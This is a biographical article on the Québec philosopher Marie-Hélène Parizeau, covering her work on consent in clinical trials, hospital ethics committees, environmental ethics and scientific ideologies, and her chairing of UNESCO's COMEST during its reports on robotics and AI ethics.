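# Marie-Hélène Parizeau: philosopher, bioethicist and former chair of UNESCO's COMEST

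## Education and early work in bioethics, 1980 to 2001

Marie-Hélène Parizeau is a Québec philosopher who works on bioethics, environmental ethics and the philosophy of technology. She joined Université Laval's Faculty of Philosophy in Québec City in 1987. Readers outside Canada mostly know her as a former chair of COMEST, a UNESCO commission. During her time there, the commission wrote a report on the ethics of robots and a preliminary study on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

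Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise, such as when a doctor may stop treating a dying patient or what researchers may do with a human embryo. Parizeau later broadened her use of the word to include environmental ethics, the study of what people owe to nature, to other species and to future generations. COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, is a body of experts that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

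### Consent to clinical trials

Parizeau earned a bachelor's degree in biology at the Université de Montréal in 1980 and then turned to philosophy. She wrote her doctoral thesis at Université Paris XII under Anne Fagot-Largeault, a philosopher and physician. The thesis, on the ethical concept of consent to clinical trials, won the Prix Maurice Rapin, a French prize in medical ethics, in 1988.

Parizeau, then using the surname Parizeau-Crépeau, examined in *La notion éthique de consentement en recherches cliniques* (1986) whether a doctor has the right to impose the conditions of a clinical trial on a patient who does not need it. She drew on results from her research in French psychiatry. Doctors ordinarily offer patients the treatment with the best record against their illness. In a large controlled trial, however, chance often decides whether a patient gets the new drug or the comparison,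 which may be a placebo, and in many trials neither doctor nor patient knows which one it is.

Clinical trials were common in France when Parizeau-Crépeau wrote about them. Fagot-Largeault estimated that French researchers ran about 2,000 trial protocols a year on some 100,000 people, which gave each person a one in ten chance of being in a trial during their lifetime. Parizeau-Crépeau warned that France kept no official statistics on this. She did not object to trials as such. Researchers can only learn whether an antidepressant works by testing it on depressed patients, so a society that wants new drugs has already made a moral choice to let a few people take substances whose effects nobody knows well.

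She took two conditions for such an experiment from the international codes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, made the subject's consent essential and let the subject stop at any time. It also required sound science, which she treated as a moral demand in its own right, because subjects run their risks for nothing if a trial's method is too poor to give a valid result. The Helsinki declaration of 1964 and its Tokyo revision of 1975 loosened the consent condition. They separated research meant to treat the patient from research with a purely scientific aim, and for the first kind they let the doctor judge how much the patient could bear to hear. Guidelines from 1982 by the World Health Organization and the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences dropped that distinction, which she thought artificial. They required researchers to ask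 for consent in every case, and added review by an independent committee because they treated consent as an imperfect protection for children, prisoners and the mentally ill.

Parizeau-Crépeau used the American consent form as her working model for what consent has to contain. The form described the drugs in the trial, the trial's purpose and its relation to the illness, the alternative treatment, the risks and side effects, and the benefit the patient could expect. The patient could withdraw, and could question the doctor or the ethics committee. She thought the doctor also had to make sure that the patient had understood the information, and had to leave the patient free to refuse.

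She then asked some thirty hospital psychiatrists what they did in practice. About a quarter did not ask for consent. They told patients that they were switching them to a drug they judged more effective, and they alone weighed the risks. About half sought what she called assent, meaning that the patient went along with the doctor's choice. Some of these avoided the word "trial" and spoke of a new drug that was not yet on the market. Others said that it was a trial but limited the details they gave, depending on the patient, because they feared that full information would cause anxiety or even work against the treatment. The remaining quarter tried to obtain free and informed consent. They explained that the drug's efficacy was still unproven, described the double-blind procedure and sometimes the random allocation, and checked that the patient had understood. A quarter of thirty is only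 seven or eight doctors, and all of them were describing their own conduct, so any errors in their answers probably make them look more scrupulous than they were.

Some of the psychiatrists who settled for assent argued that mental suffering weakens a patient's judgment, so the patient is not really free and cannot give real consent. Parizeau-Crépeau answered that asking for consent itself helps to make the patient free. Once the doctor has made clear the difference between a trial and ordinary care, the patient can refuse, take part, or knowingly leave the decision to the doctor. A doctor who does not ask decides alone, whether for the patient's good, for the good of future patients, or for career or money. Parizeau-Crépeau granted that some of these motives remain morally acceptable.

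This answer works best for patients whose judgment is only somewhat impaired. She accepted that delirious patients cannot give authentic consent. For them she relied on third parties and ethics committees, but she insisted that the psychiatrist still had a duty to seek assent. She concluded that asking for consent makes an experiment on a person morally acceptable, provided that the person is able to decide. This condition is especially important in psychiatry, where doctors and patients may disagree about whether the patient is able to decide.

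Parizeau already had experience as a member of the ethics committee at the Henri-Mondor hospital in Créteil, outside Paris. Most French protocols submitted to the committee lacked a consent form, while every American one included it. The committee's work included drafting the missing forms with the researchers, who were often sceptical and resisted.

### Laval and the bioethics dictionary

At Laval, Parizeau worked with GREM, a medical ethics research group of philosophers, theologians, lawyers and physicians. In October 1988 the group and her faculty hosted a colloquium on the methods and foundations of bioethics. Parizeau edited the proceedings, *Bioéthique* (1989), and in the foreword she condensed the definitions then in circulation. On this account, bioethics deals with biomedical science and technique as applied to human beings. It tries to clarify the resulting moral problems and reach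 a decision, which requires several disciplines. She added that the definition was still vague. It was also narrow, leaving out animals, species and landscapes. At the colloquium, the environment came up only in the closing lecture, when the philosopher Fernand Couturier talked about the greenhouse effect and toxic chemicals.

Her own chapter surveyed bioethics research in Québec. She found plenty of activity but too few trained people. No Québec university offered a master's or doctoral programme specifically in bioethics, nursing schools could not find qualified ethics teachers, and junior colleges often turned to a hospital chaplain. Research was mostly empirical and seldom addressed basic ethical questions. Some researchers worried that money from drug companies would steer their work or lead them to censor themselves. They also complained of a severe shortage of bioethics books in French.

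The dictionary she edited with the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois in 1993, *Les Mots de la bioéthique*, met part of that need. Students of bioethics had had a four-volume American encyclopedia since 1978, which Parizeau had used for her article on consent, but French had no equivalent. In his review, Ruelland (1994) called the dictionary the first of its kind in the language and counted 135 entries by 39 contributors, most of them from Belgium and Québec. Each entry gives a definition, then a history, then the ethical problems. The entry on the criteria of death, for example, begins with the fact that nobody can fix the exact moment at which a person dies. It then traces the tests that societies used to establish death until the 1960s, when resuscitation techniques made the older ones inadequate, and goes on to brain death and organ removal. Contributors argued for their own views, and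 cross-references linked related entries. Ruelland praised the dictionary almost without reservation, but he was not entirely independent, since he had contributed a paper to the 1988 colloquium.

### Hospital ethics committees

In 1989 Québec's health ministry and GREM made the first full survey of ethics committees in the province's hospitals. Research ethics committees, like the one in Créteil, approve or reject experiments, while clinical ethics committees deal with ordinary care and only advise. Clinical committees discuss difficult cases, draft guidelines and try to interest hospital staff in ethics. Parizeau also served on clinical committees in Québec hospitals, according to Dhillon Marty's short online biography, *Marie-Helene Parizeau*.

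Between 1991 and 1993 the group studied the clinical committees more closely. Its members read minutes and correspondence, sat in on meetings and interviewed participants. Parizeau edited the results as *Hôpital & Éthique* in 1995. In a later report for the ministry, she summed up the finding by saying that legally backed professional norms had eclipsed normative ethics. The committees tended to decide what a competent nurse or doctor should do instead of asking what was right, as they were supposed to.

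That report, *Rapport d'enquête concernant les activités des comités d'éthique clinique* (Parizeau, 1999), updated the survey. It counted 74 clinical committees in 1998, against 38 in 1989, and described this as nearly a doubling. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the 74 includes ten committees that also reviewed research, while the 38 leaves out fifteen such mixed committees. With mixed committees included in both years, the number rose from 53 to 74, or about 40 per cent. The two surveys also differed in reach. The first covered 220 hospitals, 96 per cent of which responded. The second went to 579 addresses of all kinds, including youth protection centres and nursing homes, and about half responded.

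The committees most often received cases about stopping or withholding treatment, followed by levels of care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Consent, the subject of Parizeau's thesis, came next, tied with cases about patients unable to decide and the role of their families. But 27 of the 72 committees that described their activities had produced nothing in the previous year. Parizeau blamed this partly on volunteers wearing out after four or five years. Hospital mergers had stalled other committees.

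Parizeau mainly criticised the committees' membership. Doctors, nurses and administrators filled most of the seats, and outsiders were a minority or absent. She argued that without a better balance, hospital ethics would remain a discussion among professionals about their own conduct, when it should be a place where they and the public work out norms together. She observed that the most active committees had outside members trained in ethics, whether lawyers, theologians or philosophers. The survey cannot show that these members made the committees more active, since active committees may simply be better at attracting them, and Parizeau, as a philosopher, had a reason to favour the first explanation. She did not think more ethicists would always help, however. One ethicist sat on seven committees, and she worried that this would make the committees all work alike.

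She had become warier of research ethics committees than she was in 1986. She still thought they were necessary, because sick people bear the physical risk of research and have to be able to trust it. But she called the American system of rules, from which she had taken her model of a consent form, "a model to avoid" because of its legal and administrative bulk. She also thought that the 1998 policy statement of Canada's three federal research councils tended to reduce research ethics to compliance with an administrative norm, which a signed form could satisfy even if the patient had not decided anything.

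### From the patient to nature

During the 1990s Parizeau also spent time at McGill University in Montréal, where she directed a research chair in environmental ethics named after the university and Hydro-Québec, the province's public electricity company. Accounts of the dates differ. One lists her as a visiting professor there in 1995. ScholarLink's *Dr. Marie Hélène Parizeau*, an automated profile and a weak source, lists an associate professorship in McGill's geography department from 1997 to 1999, followed by a full professorship at Laval. The two could be separate stays. She kept her ties with Laval, where she was drafting the committee questionnaires with her research group in September 1997. By the time of the 1999 report, the group had changed its name from medical ethics to "medical and environmental" ethics.

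At McGill, Parizeau extended her research to biodiversity and sustainable development. She edited *La biodiversité* (1997), a collection of texts whose subtitle translates as "conserve everything or exploit everything?" It appeared in the same series on science, ethics and society as the dictionary.

Her earlier work offered no ready answer to a question like that. A patient can accept or refuse a risk, and a relative or committee can try to work out what a patient who cannot decide would want, but a forest has no wishes to consult. The case for protecting it must rest on something else. An ecologist's description of the forest is not enough, because facts about species do not by themselves establish what anyone should do. Parizeau was still working on this difficulty a quarter of a century later, in the conference abstract *La biodiversité est-elle une valeur universalisable ?* (2023). She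 argued that a moral duty to value biodiversity is not self-evident, because it requires a step from a judgment of fact to a judgment of value. She was wary of letting that step pass unnoticed in ecology, because culture and ethics could then become subordinate to biological constraints. She proposed to examine the status of protected areas as a practical case.

From 1998 Parizeau also worked outside the university, doing research with environmental organisations, in particular on a project for a regional park in Lebanon. In 2001 she and Soheil Kash edited *Pluralisme, modernité et monde arabe*, which publishers in Québec, Brussels and Beirut issued jointly. Its subtitle lists bioethics with politics and human rights, a wider scope than that of her first research, which began in a hospital ward.

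Others in the field were moving in the same direction. The 922-page *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique* (Hottois and Missa, 2001) succeeded the 1993 dictionary, this time without Parizeau as an editor. Its subtitle named the environment and biotechnology alongside medicine. The Canada Research Chair that Parizeau took up at Laval in 2002 had bioethics and environmental ethics in its title.

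## Research chair and critique of scientific ideologies, 2002 to 2016

The Canada Research Chairs programme helps Canadian universities attract and keep leading researchers. Parizeau's chair was in the upper of its two tiers, which is for experienced researchers with a worldwide reputation. The chair came with $200,000 a year for seven years and was renewable at least once, according to Université Laval's March 2003 announcement, *De l'Empire romain à la pharmacogénomique*. The money paid for her salary and the chair's research. Raphaël Larrère, a French research director, wrote in his preface to Parizeau's *Biotechnologie, nanotechnologie, écologie* (2010) that the money also let her hire an assistant, offer a postdoctoral grant or two and invite foreign professors.

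The chair began in 2002 according to a leaflet from Université Lyon 3, but in 2003 according to Larrère and the back cover of Parizeau's book. Perhaps the term formally started some months before the university announced it. The end date is less clear. One seven-year term would have ended in 2009 or 2010, but the back cover, printed in October 2010, still lists her as chairholder. Either she had won a renewal or the publisher used a slightly old biography. A full second term would have lasted until 2016 or 2017.

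Université Laval expected her to work on the human genome and cloning, and to connect biomedical ethics with environmental ethics. It also mentioned traditional farming knowledge and sustainable development in poorer countries. By 2008 she had given the programme a more political aim. According to a leaflet from Université Lyon 3, she criticised the ethical theories behind particular questions to bring in politics, globalisation and relations between North and South.

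Nature reserves are a good example of what she meant. According to Larrère, Parizeau objected to large conservation organisations and industrialised countries imposing parks on tropical countries without considering what the inhabitants needed. Her park project in Lebanon, which began in 2004, was her attempt at an alternative. It roughly followed the model of France's regional parks, where people live and farm inside the boundaries, so that protecting biodiversity would also improve local living conditions. She spent a few weeks there every year.

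*Canada Research Chair celebrations* (Moore, 2008) listed Parizeau among the chairholders on a panel about sustainable development and climate change. She was also a member of the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, which advises the Québec government. Dhillon Marty gave no dates for her membership, and they remain unknown.

### Genes and modified crops

In the magazine interview *La science en quête d'humanité*, Parizeau (2004) said that Westerners had mostly associated science with progress until Hiroshima and had been ambivalent about it since. For people outside the West, she said, science recalled "the weapons by which they were colonised". She mentioned her work in Lebanon but no surveys, so this very broad claim about most of humanity is best taken as an impression. It helps explain why she wanted North-South relations in bioethics.

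Much of the interview was about population DNA banks, which combine blood samples with information about people's health and habits so that researchers can separate the effects of genes from those of the environment. Parizeau accepted that the banks had scientific value, but she thought genetics had become so dominant that people forgot how many diseases the environment triggers. She said that tests for susceptibility, such as those for familial breast cancer, gave indications but very few certainties. She blamed "a certain scientistic ideology" for bringing back the idea of destiny, which she thought society had lost along with Christianity, and said that people now looked for their fate in their genes instead of in the sky.

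She also feared discrimination. Scientists kept asking about genes for criminality, homosexuality or addiction, and a bank might sort old-stock Quebecers from immigrants. Ethnicity is a social construction, she argued, and genetics could make a prejudice look like a scientific truth. One of her examples was weak. She said there was no reason to believe that people from Lac-Saint-Jean, a region north of Québec City, carried more diseases than other groups, but geneticists know the region for its high rates of certain hereditary disorders, because much of its population descends from a small number of settlers. She may have meant that they do not carry more disease overall. Her fear of discrimination still applies where groups differ genetically, and may be more pressing there.

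Parizeau was convinced that the ability to modify a species' genes was of obvious interest to humans, but she blamed companies for trying to introduce genetically modified organisms (GMOs) without the public noticing and with too few studies of their effects on health, farming and the environment. By the time anyone asked what the technique was for and who profited from it, supporters and opponents had become entrenched, and ordinary citizens could hardly form a judgment.

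Bioethics was supposed to prevent this. Parizeau saw it as a place where scientists, politicians, companies and people from the humanities could talk to one another, and also as a place for criticism. She thought the law was not enough on its own, and compared it to a floor, with ethics as the ceiling and real life in between. She also thought lay people should take part. Larrère traced this idea to Parizeau's master's thesis in the early 1980s, in which she argued that the public should help steer research, especially genetic manipulation.

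Parizeau wanted scientists to use what power they had and refuse work that was useless or too dangerous. Yet companies often set their research goals, with the complicity of governments, and those who resisted got little funding. Few scientists seem likely to refuse work if it costs them their funding, and Parizeau herself said that individual moral action would not be enough. She also wanted citizens to organise. Although her chair at McGill had carried Hydro-Québec's name, she praised the opponents of the company's Suroît power plant for insisting on being part of the debate.

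### What a scientific ideology is

Parizeau developed these concerns into a theory in two lectures, in Lyon on 2 December 2008 and in Paris two days later. A discussion group at Inra, the French agricultural research institute, organised the lectures, and *Biotechnologie, nanotechnologie, écologie* is their revised text.

Parizeau started from a concern she had on research ethics committees, whose members could check whether an experiment was safe and its subjects had consented, but generally left open whether the research was socially useful. People returned to that question later, when a discovery had become a product and was already controversial. She thought societies had become better at handling it since the 1970s. Regulators gave more weight to social risks, such as parents in India using ultrasound scans, meant to detect malformations, to identify and abort girls. They also took uncertainty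 more seriously after mad cow disease and HIV-contaminated blood, disasters whose risk scientists had considered practically nil. Public debate had begun to precede some research, too. She found this reassuring, but worried that the debates on GMOs and embryonic stem cells had quickly become dogmatic.

This research was mostly what she called technoscience, in which science and technique depend on each other and cannot be separated. She tied the term to a globalised capitalist economy that needs new technology to grow. In her view, this economy had produced successive bubbles in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, each of which began in the United States.

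"Ideology" was an awkward word for Parizeau's purpose because Napoleon had made it a term of mockery, Marx and Engels had reinvented it, and the sociologist Raymond Aron had defined it as "my adversary's idea". She therefore used the narrower concept of "scientific ideology" from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science. A scientific ideology is a discourse that borrows the authority of an existing science in a neighbouring field to legitimate claims that science has not established. It occupies a field in which another science will later establish itself. Canguilhem's best-known example was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who applied a law of development from embryology to whole societies.

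Parizeau placed this concept in a broader account of how social values, research and technical practice influence one another. Scholars usually study how technology changes society. Assisted reproduction, for instance, allows a child to have two biological mothers, one who provides the egg and one who carries the pregnancy, which lawmakers had never imagined. Parizeau wanted to study how society's dominant ideas influence a new discipline. She argued that such ideas shape the discipline for a while, and may even make it more productive, until scientific method displaces them. She added that they can then continue to circulate in public debate with the prestige of the science they came from.

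On this view, ideology is part of the working science from the start, whereas in Canguilhem's formula it comes before the science. Parizeau had therefore set herself the harder task of separating the two while researchers were still using both.

### The book of life and natural evolution

Her first case was the Human Genome Project, launched around 1990 to sequence human DNA. Its promoters presented it as the ultimate chance to read "the great book of Life". Parizeau saw this as genetic reductionism, the belief that one understands a living thing by breaking it down into its DNA and genes. She found the same belief in some discussions of individualised genetic medicine. Canguilhem's scheme fits quite well here, because promises about a kind of medicine that hardly existed relied on the authority of an established science, molecular biology. Parizeau also traced the history back to eugenics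 and asked whether a "liberal" eugenics was coming, in which parents rather than the state do the selecting.

But it was a fairly safe case, because she was judging the project's promises partly in hindsight. Researchers had completed the sequence in 2003, five years before the lectures, and she had already complained in 2004 that genetics could identify diseases but offered almost no treatments.

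She next examined two arguments about evolution. Defenders of transgenesis, the transfer of genes between organisms, justified GMOs by saying that transgenesis was as natural as evolution and at most accelerated the changes in a species' genes. Conservation biologists held that natural evolution had a value of its own, which set the limits within which scientists should protect biological diversity. They used an ecosystem's natural evolution as a criterion for protecting an area. Parizeau concluded that each side had its own ideology of nature, built into its scientific practice.

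The comparison is useful because both sides relied on evolution but came to opposite attitudes towards intervention. Evolutionary biology alone cannot have led them there, so each side also needed a value judgement. The defenders of transgenesis needed to assume that whatever resembles a natural process is acceptable, and the conservationists that natural processes deserve protection. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a person could approve of modified maize in a field and still want the forest next to it left alone.

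Parizeau was sympathetic to conservation but, to her credit, treated it the same way as genetic engineering. She connected conservation biology with the American myth of wilderness, a nature without people in it. This was the theory behind her complaint about parks, since planners who think of nature as empty tend to see the inhabitants as intruders. Her chapter ended with a crisis in conservation biology and the rise of an ecology of "co-evolution". If that newer ecology displaces the wilderness idea, conservation biology will be an example of a science outgrowing its ideology, as her theory predicts.

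### Nanotechnology and the problem of hindsight

Canguilhem applied his concept to the past, where he could tell an ideology from early, clumsy science because he knew which science came afterwards. Nobody knows this about a discipline that is still forming, and a claim that sounds inflated today may turn out to be right.

Parizeau was aware of the difficulty and chose nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, as her test. In 2008 the field was still forming out of several disciplines. She traced one of its leading ideas to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which treated the human being as a complex machine. Cybernetics was also linked to artificial intelligence and robotics, which she returned to years later in *La société robotisée*. She argued that nanotechnology had taken the ideology of the cyborg,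 a hybrid of human and machine, from this background. Adherents of this ideology presented the hybrid as the result of humans and technology evolving together, and so as a change in the course of natural evolution.

This history is plausible, but it is an incomplete test of her theory. It shows that people talked about cyborgs in connection with nanotechnology, but not that such talk influenced what laboratories did, and much of their work was on things like coatings and new materials. Her theory also implies that nanotechnologists would drop the idea as their methods matured, and in 2008 it was too early to check that.

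Parizeau responded to the problem of hindsight mainly by claiming less for the concept, without professing to know which ideas a future science would discard. She offered "tools for thinking" drawn from philosophy and the history of science, and used them to look for values that had come to be treated as scientific statements. Citizens and politicians could then debate these values as values. She described this work with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase "to think what we are doing" and saw it as preparation for collective political judgment. She wanted the debate to include alternatives to the dominant model of research.

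The answer works for claims that go beyond the evidence of their own time. For example, people could see without any later science that a susceptibility test does not settle a patient's future. The answer works less well as a guide to which research to support. Parizeau granted that ideologies can help a science develop, so critics who drove one out early might do harm, and she had no way to tell them when it would. People can also use the label against any research they dislike, as in Aron's joke. Her even-handedness gave some protection against this, but others could use the method without being even-handed.

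### The series *Bioéthique critique*

Parizeau also directs *Bioéthique critique* ("critical bioethics"), a book series at the Presses de l'Université Laval. Several of its volumes take up the themes of the chair. With Soheil Kash, the Lebanese philosopher who had worked with her on the 2001 collection, she edited the 2005 volume *De l'inégalité dans le dialogue des cultures*, which covers globalisation, health and the environment. In a review, Zanardi (2006) wrote that the book starts from the view that the poorest bear risks first, and that it treats technology as a source of deep inequality because only developed countries can afford research. Zanardi also noted Parizeau's point that people often question scientists about phenomena they do not yet understand. The typical case was mad cow disease, which the public already saw as a catastrophe when scientists did not yet see a crisis.

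Parizeau and Kash followed it in 2006 with *Néoracisme et dérives génétiques*, on "neo-racism" and the misuse of genetics, a subject related to her concerns about DNA banks. Visciano (2008) reviewed it for *Les Cahiers de droit*, Laval's law journal. In 2007 Parizeau edited *L'être humain, l'animal et la technique* with Georges Chapouthier, a French biologist and philosopher. The title adds animals to the pairing of humans and machines in her nanotechnology chapter. She had also served on committees that protect laboratory animals.

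The series later expanded to Japanese thought with a 2015 volume that Parizeau edited with Jacynthe Tremblay. In 2016, Parizeau and Kash published *À chacun son développement durable ?* ("To each their own sustainable development?"), a 367-page collection subtitled "from cultural diversity to nanotechnologies". In the 2004 interview, Parizeau had presented sustainable development as a promising alternative to the modern habit of treating nature as a stock of resources, because it lets people use nature within limits and with future generations in mind. She had not said who should set those limits, although she criticised parks in tropical countries because outsiders had imposed them.

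## Member and chair of UNESCO's ethics commission, 2012 to 2019

Parizeau became chair of COMEST in 2016, the year that collection appeared. An annex to the commission's 2019 study on artificial intelligence lists her as a member from 2012 to 2019, vice-chair in 2014 and 2015, and chair from 2016 to 2019. According to Gènéthique (2017), a French bioethics news service, the commission's 18 members each serve four years, so she served two full terms.

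Dhillon Marty's biography of Parizeau lists her as chair since 2015. Perhaps the members elected her late that year for a term that began the following January, but this is a guess. The biography still calls her chair, which is out of date. By October 2019, the programme of a Paris workshop described her as the outgoing chair and named Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, as president.

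The reports COMEST adopted in these years are collective texts. Parizeau chaired the commission and helped coordinate some of the work, but her colleagues had to agree to the wording, so readers cannot safely attribute any particular sentence to her.

### Water, climate and a meeting in Québec

COMEST met at Laval around the start of October 2014, while Parizeau was vice-chair. One of the three subjects Université Laval announced for the meeting was the ethics of converging technologies (those that combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science) and what they would mean for sustainable development. Parizeau had lectured on much the same subject in 2008. Another subject was inequality in the ethical governance of science, also a familiar concern of hers.

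The members also discussed revising the 1974 Recommendation on the status of scientific researchers. UNESCO's member states adopted the new version in 2017, recognising that researchers may speak openly about the ethical and social value of a project and may withdraw, on grounds of conscience, from one that undermines human welfare. A researcher who withdraws can still lose the grant, so this right does not solve the funding problem that Parizeau had raised in 2004.

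Laval's Hydro-Québec institute for environment, development and society then organised a public symposium on water security on 3 October. The commission kept water on its agenda and in 2018 issued a report on the ethics of oceans, fresh water and coasts. It had also worked on climate ethics since before Parizeau joined. In November 2017 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding declaration of ethical principles on climate change, which include preventing harm, taking precautions when the science is uncertain, and treating people fairly. The commission's role in the declaration was advisory.

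### The 2017 report on robots

The idea for a report on robots came from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists founded to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Its president automatically has a seat on COMEST, and the British physicist John Finney filled it as a deputy from 2012 to 2017, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Pugwash was most concerned about armed drones and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The commission covered a much wider subject, including robots in hospitals, schools, farms and homes. Its working group met in Québec in March 2017, and COMEST adopted the report on 14 September.

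The commission distinguished deterministic robots from cognitive ones. A deterministic robot follows its program, so its behaviour is predictable in principle, even if the program is complicated. A cognitive robot learns from experience and, according to a summary by Alliance VITA, a French pro-life association, can recalibrate its own algorithms. Its makers therefore cannot fully predict what it will do.

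This matters when a robot hurts someone. If a factory arm swings too far because of a programming error, an investigator can find the error and the company that made it. But suppose a care robot spends a year learning from the residents of a nursing home, then drops one of them and breaks the resident's hip. The designer, the manufacturer and the nursing home each have a fairly good excuse. The designer never wrote the instruction that caused the fall, the manufacturer sold a machine that worked, and the nursing home may have used it as the manual advised.

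A robot has no money to pay damages and is not affected by punishment, so the people around it have to divide the responsibility, preferably before an accident. The commission wanted a framework that would work at every level of regulation, from engineers' codes of conduct to national laws and international conventions. Codes of conduct probably matter more than usual for learning machines, because a law that punishes a specific fault is hard to apply when nobody can find the fault. But Parizeau had seen in Québec's hospitals how professional norms can displace ethics.

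Accounts differ on whether the commission recommended a ban on autonomous weapons or only raised the possibility. British Pugwash listed "the complete prohibition of the development and use of autonomous weapons" among the recommendations. Alliance VITA quoted a passage in which the commission asked whether armed drones and autonomous weapons should be banned. Pugwash had campaigned on the issue and may have described the result in the strongest terms it could.

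Governments have moved slowly since. After years of talks in Geneva, states decided at the UN in November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They have not agreed to a ban, though one is still possible.

### The 2019 study on artificial intelligence

In August 2018 UNESCO asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Parizeau and Verbeek coordinated an enlarged working group, which finished the *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 26 February 2019.

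The group described AI as machines that imitate functions of human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning and the use of language. It argued that AI fell within UNESCO's remit because a technology that handles knowledge affects education, science, culture and communication, the fields UNESCO works in. Algorithms already selected much of the news people read and the music they heard, and produced recommendations for doctors and judges.

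Much of the study goes through these fields in turn. In education, the group wanted schools to teach pupils how algorithms work and to strengthen their critical thinking, and engineers to study ethics. In science, it insisted that people evaluate decisions based on AI. In culture, it asked for a multilingual approach, and in communication, it worried about disinformation. It also separately discussed Africa and gender bias, which can enter a system through its training data or its designers.

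The group ended with twelve general principles. Some are broad enough that almost anyone could agree with them, such as respecting human rights and improving people's quality of life. Others are more specific: governments should report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security, and developers should be open about the data they use to train their systems. People should also weigh the benefits of each application against the environmental impact of the whole production cycle, including mining the metals and disposing of the hardware. Parizeau may have proposed this last principle, since she had combined technology and environmental ethics for two decades by then, but Verbeek or another member could equally have done so.

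The principle on autonomy requires "human control at all times", which is hard to apply. If control means that a person approves every decision, the principle would forbid most useful software, including spam filters, which make thousands of decisions unattended. If it means only that a person could switch the system off, a bank could let an algorithm refuse loans all day and still comply. The sensible reading is somewhere in between and depends on what is at stake, but the principle does not specify where.

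Like many ethicists at the time, the group mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, only in passing. A speaker at UNESCO's session "Robots: Ethical or Unethical?", held just after the robotics report came out, told the Social Trends Institute that hype about AI could be a problem, and criticised the part played in the debate by Elon Musk and by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. UNESCO also had good reason to concentrate on schools and newspapers, where it has some influence. But this focus meant that the group demanded human control without looking closely at whether people could keep it.

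The study describes AI as it was in 2019, when most systems did one kind of task, such as recognising faces or recommending songs. General-purpose models now write software and carry out long tasks as agents, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. The group's concerns about bias and disinformation still apply to them. But a person supervising an agent through a day of programming cannot check every step and may not understand them all, so "at all times" has become a much more demanding requirement.

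### From the study to the 2021 Recommendation

The working group also had to advise UNESCO on what kind of text to adopt. A UNESCO declaration states principles that member states solemnly support. A recommendation also sets norms that states are invited to put into practice through laws or other measures, and requires them to report on what they have done. Neither is a binding treaty. The group preferred a recommendation, which seems right for a technology that was changing quickly, because the reports give UNESCO a reason to return to the subject.

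The proposal went to UNESCO's Executive Board, whose members welcomed the study and congratulated the Director-General on taking up a topical question, according to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019). The General Conference, in which all member states vote, then asked for a draft.

In March 2020, after Parizeau's mandate had ended, the Director-General appointed a group of experts separate from COMEST to write the draft recommendation. It remains to be established whether she belonged to the group, which used COMEST's work as a technical basis. Its members could not meet in person because of the pandemic, and by April they were discussing UNESCO's working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* (2020) online. They finished a first version by early May. UNESCO (2020) planned a public consultation for June and July and gave the experts until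 early September to revise the text. It also warned that the draft did not necessarily represent the views of member states.

Representatives of those states negotiated for two weeks in 2021, one in April and one in June. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) put attendance at around 300 people from 102 member states, along with 49 observers. The United States, which had left UNESCO, attended as an observer. In the preamble to UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the negotiators said they were convinced that globally accepted ethical standards could play a key role in developing norms for AI. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November.

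The final Recommendation is more careful about control than the 2019 study. It accepts that people may sometimes hand control to an AI system because it does the job better, as with the spam filter, but a human must make that decision, and as a rule nobody should leave decisions about life and death to a machine. It also rules out the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is more definite than anything in the twelve principles. The Recommendation went through three rounds of drafting after the study, so it is not Parizeau's text, or even COMEST's. The commission persuaded UNESCO that it should have a recommendation and supplied much of the initial material.

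### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of institutional AI ethics think that such texts mainly help the industry, because companies that cite principles look responsible and politicians who have just endorsed them feel less pressure to pass a law. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He had sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where industry representatives outnumbered ethicists, and had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

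Metzinger was writing about the European group, but some of his criticism also applies to UNESCO. The Recommendation has no penalties, and a government that ignores it faces only an awkward report. UNESCO later set up a business council on AI ethics with Microsoft and Telefónica as co-chairs, the kind of association critics object to. In 1999, Parizeau had made a related complaint about Canada's research ethics policy.

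The best reply to the critics is that they object to the misuse of ethics, and they need ethics to make that objection. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020) that people who dismiss moral philosophy as a corporate tool make the same mistake as the companies, because both treat it as an instrument and not as a way of finding out what is right. There is also some evidence that non-binding texts do not always block binding laws. The European Union later passed its AI Act, which is binding and bans some uses of AI, and its legislators cited the guidelines that Metzinger had found so weak.

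This reply is fairly convincing for Europe, which has a parliament and courts that can turn a principle into a law. UNESCO has neither, but it can help governments that want to regulate AI and lack the expertise. It has since worked with dozens of them to assess how prepared they are. The critics are probably right about governments that only want to look responsible.

<!-- Note to the editor: S6, the Latvian translation of the 2017 robotics report, is not used here. The researcher's tool refused the English original as "not to be used", and the question of whether that covers the translation was left to you. The robotics part therefore rests on S8, S9 and S12 and gives few of the report's recommendations; it can be extended if you clear S6. -->

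## Her own work on robots, artificial intelligence and health since 2017

When COMEST's working group on robots met in Québec in March 2017, Laval was also hosting a conference on robots and society. The conference led to a 21-chapter book, which Parizeau edited with Kash and published in 2019, her last year as chair. The chapter she wrote alone is the best guide to her own views on robots.

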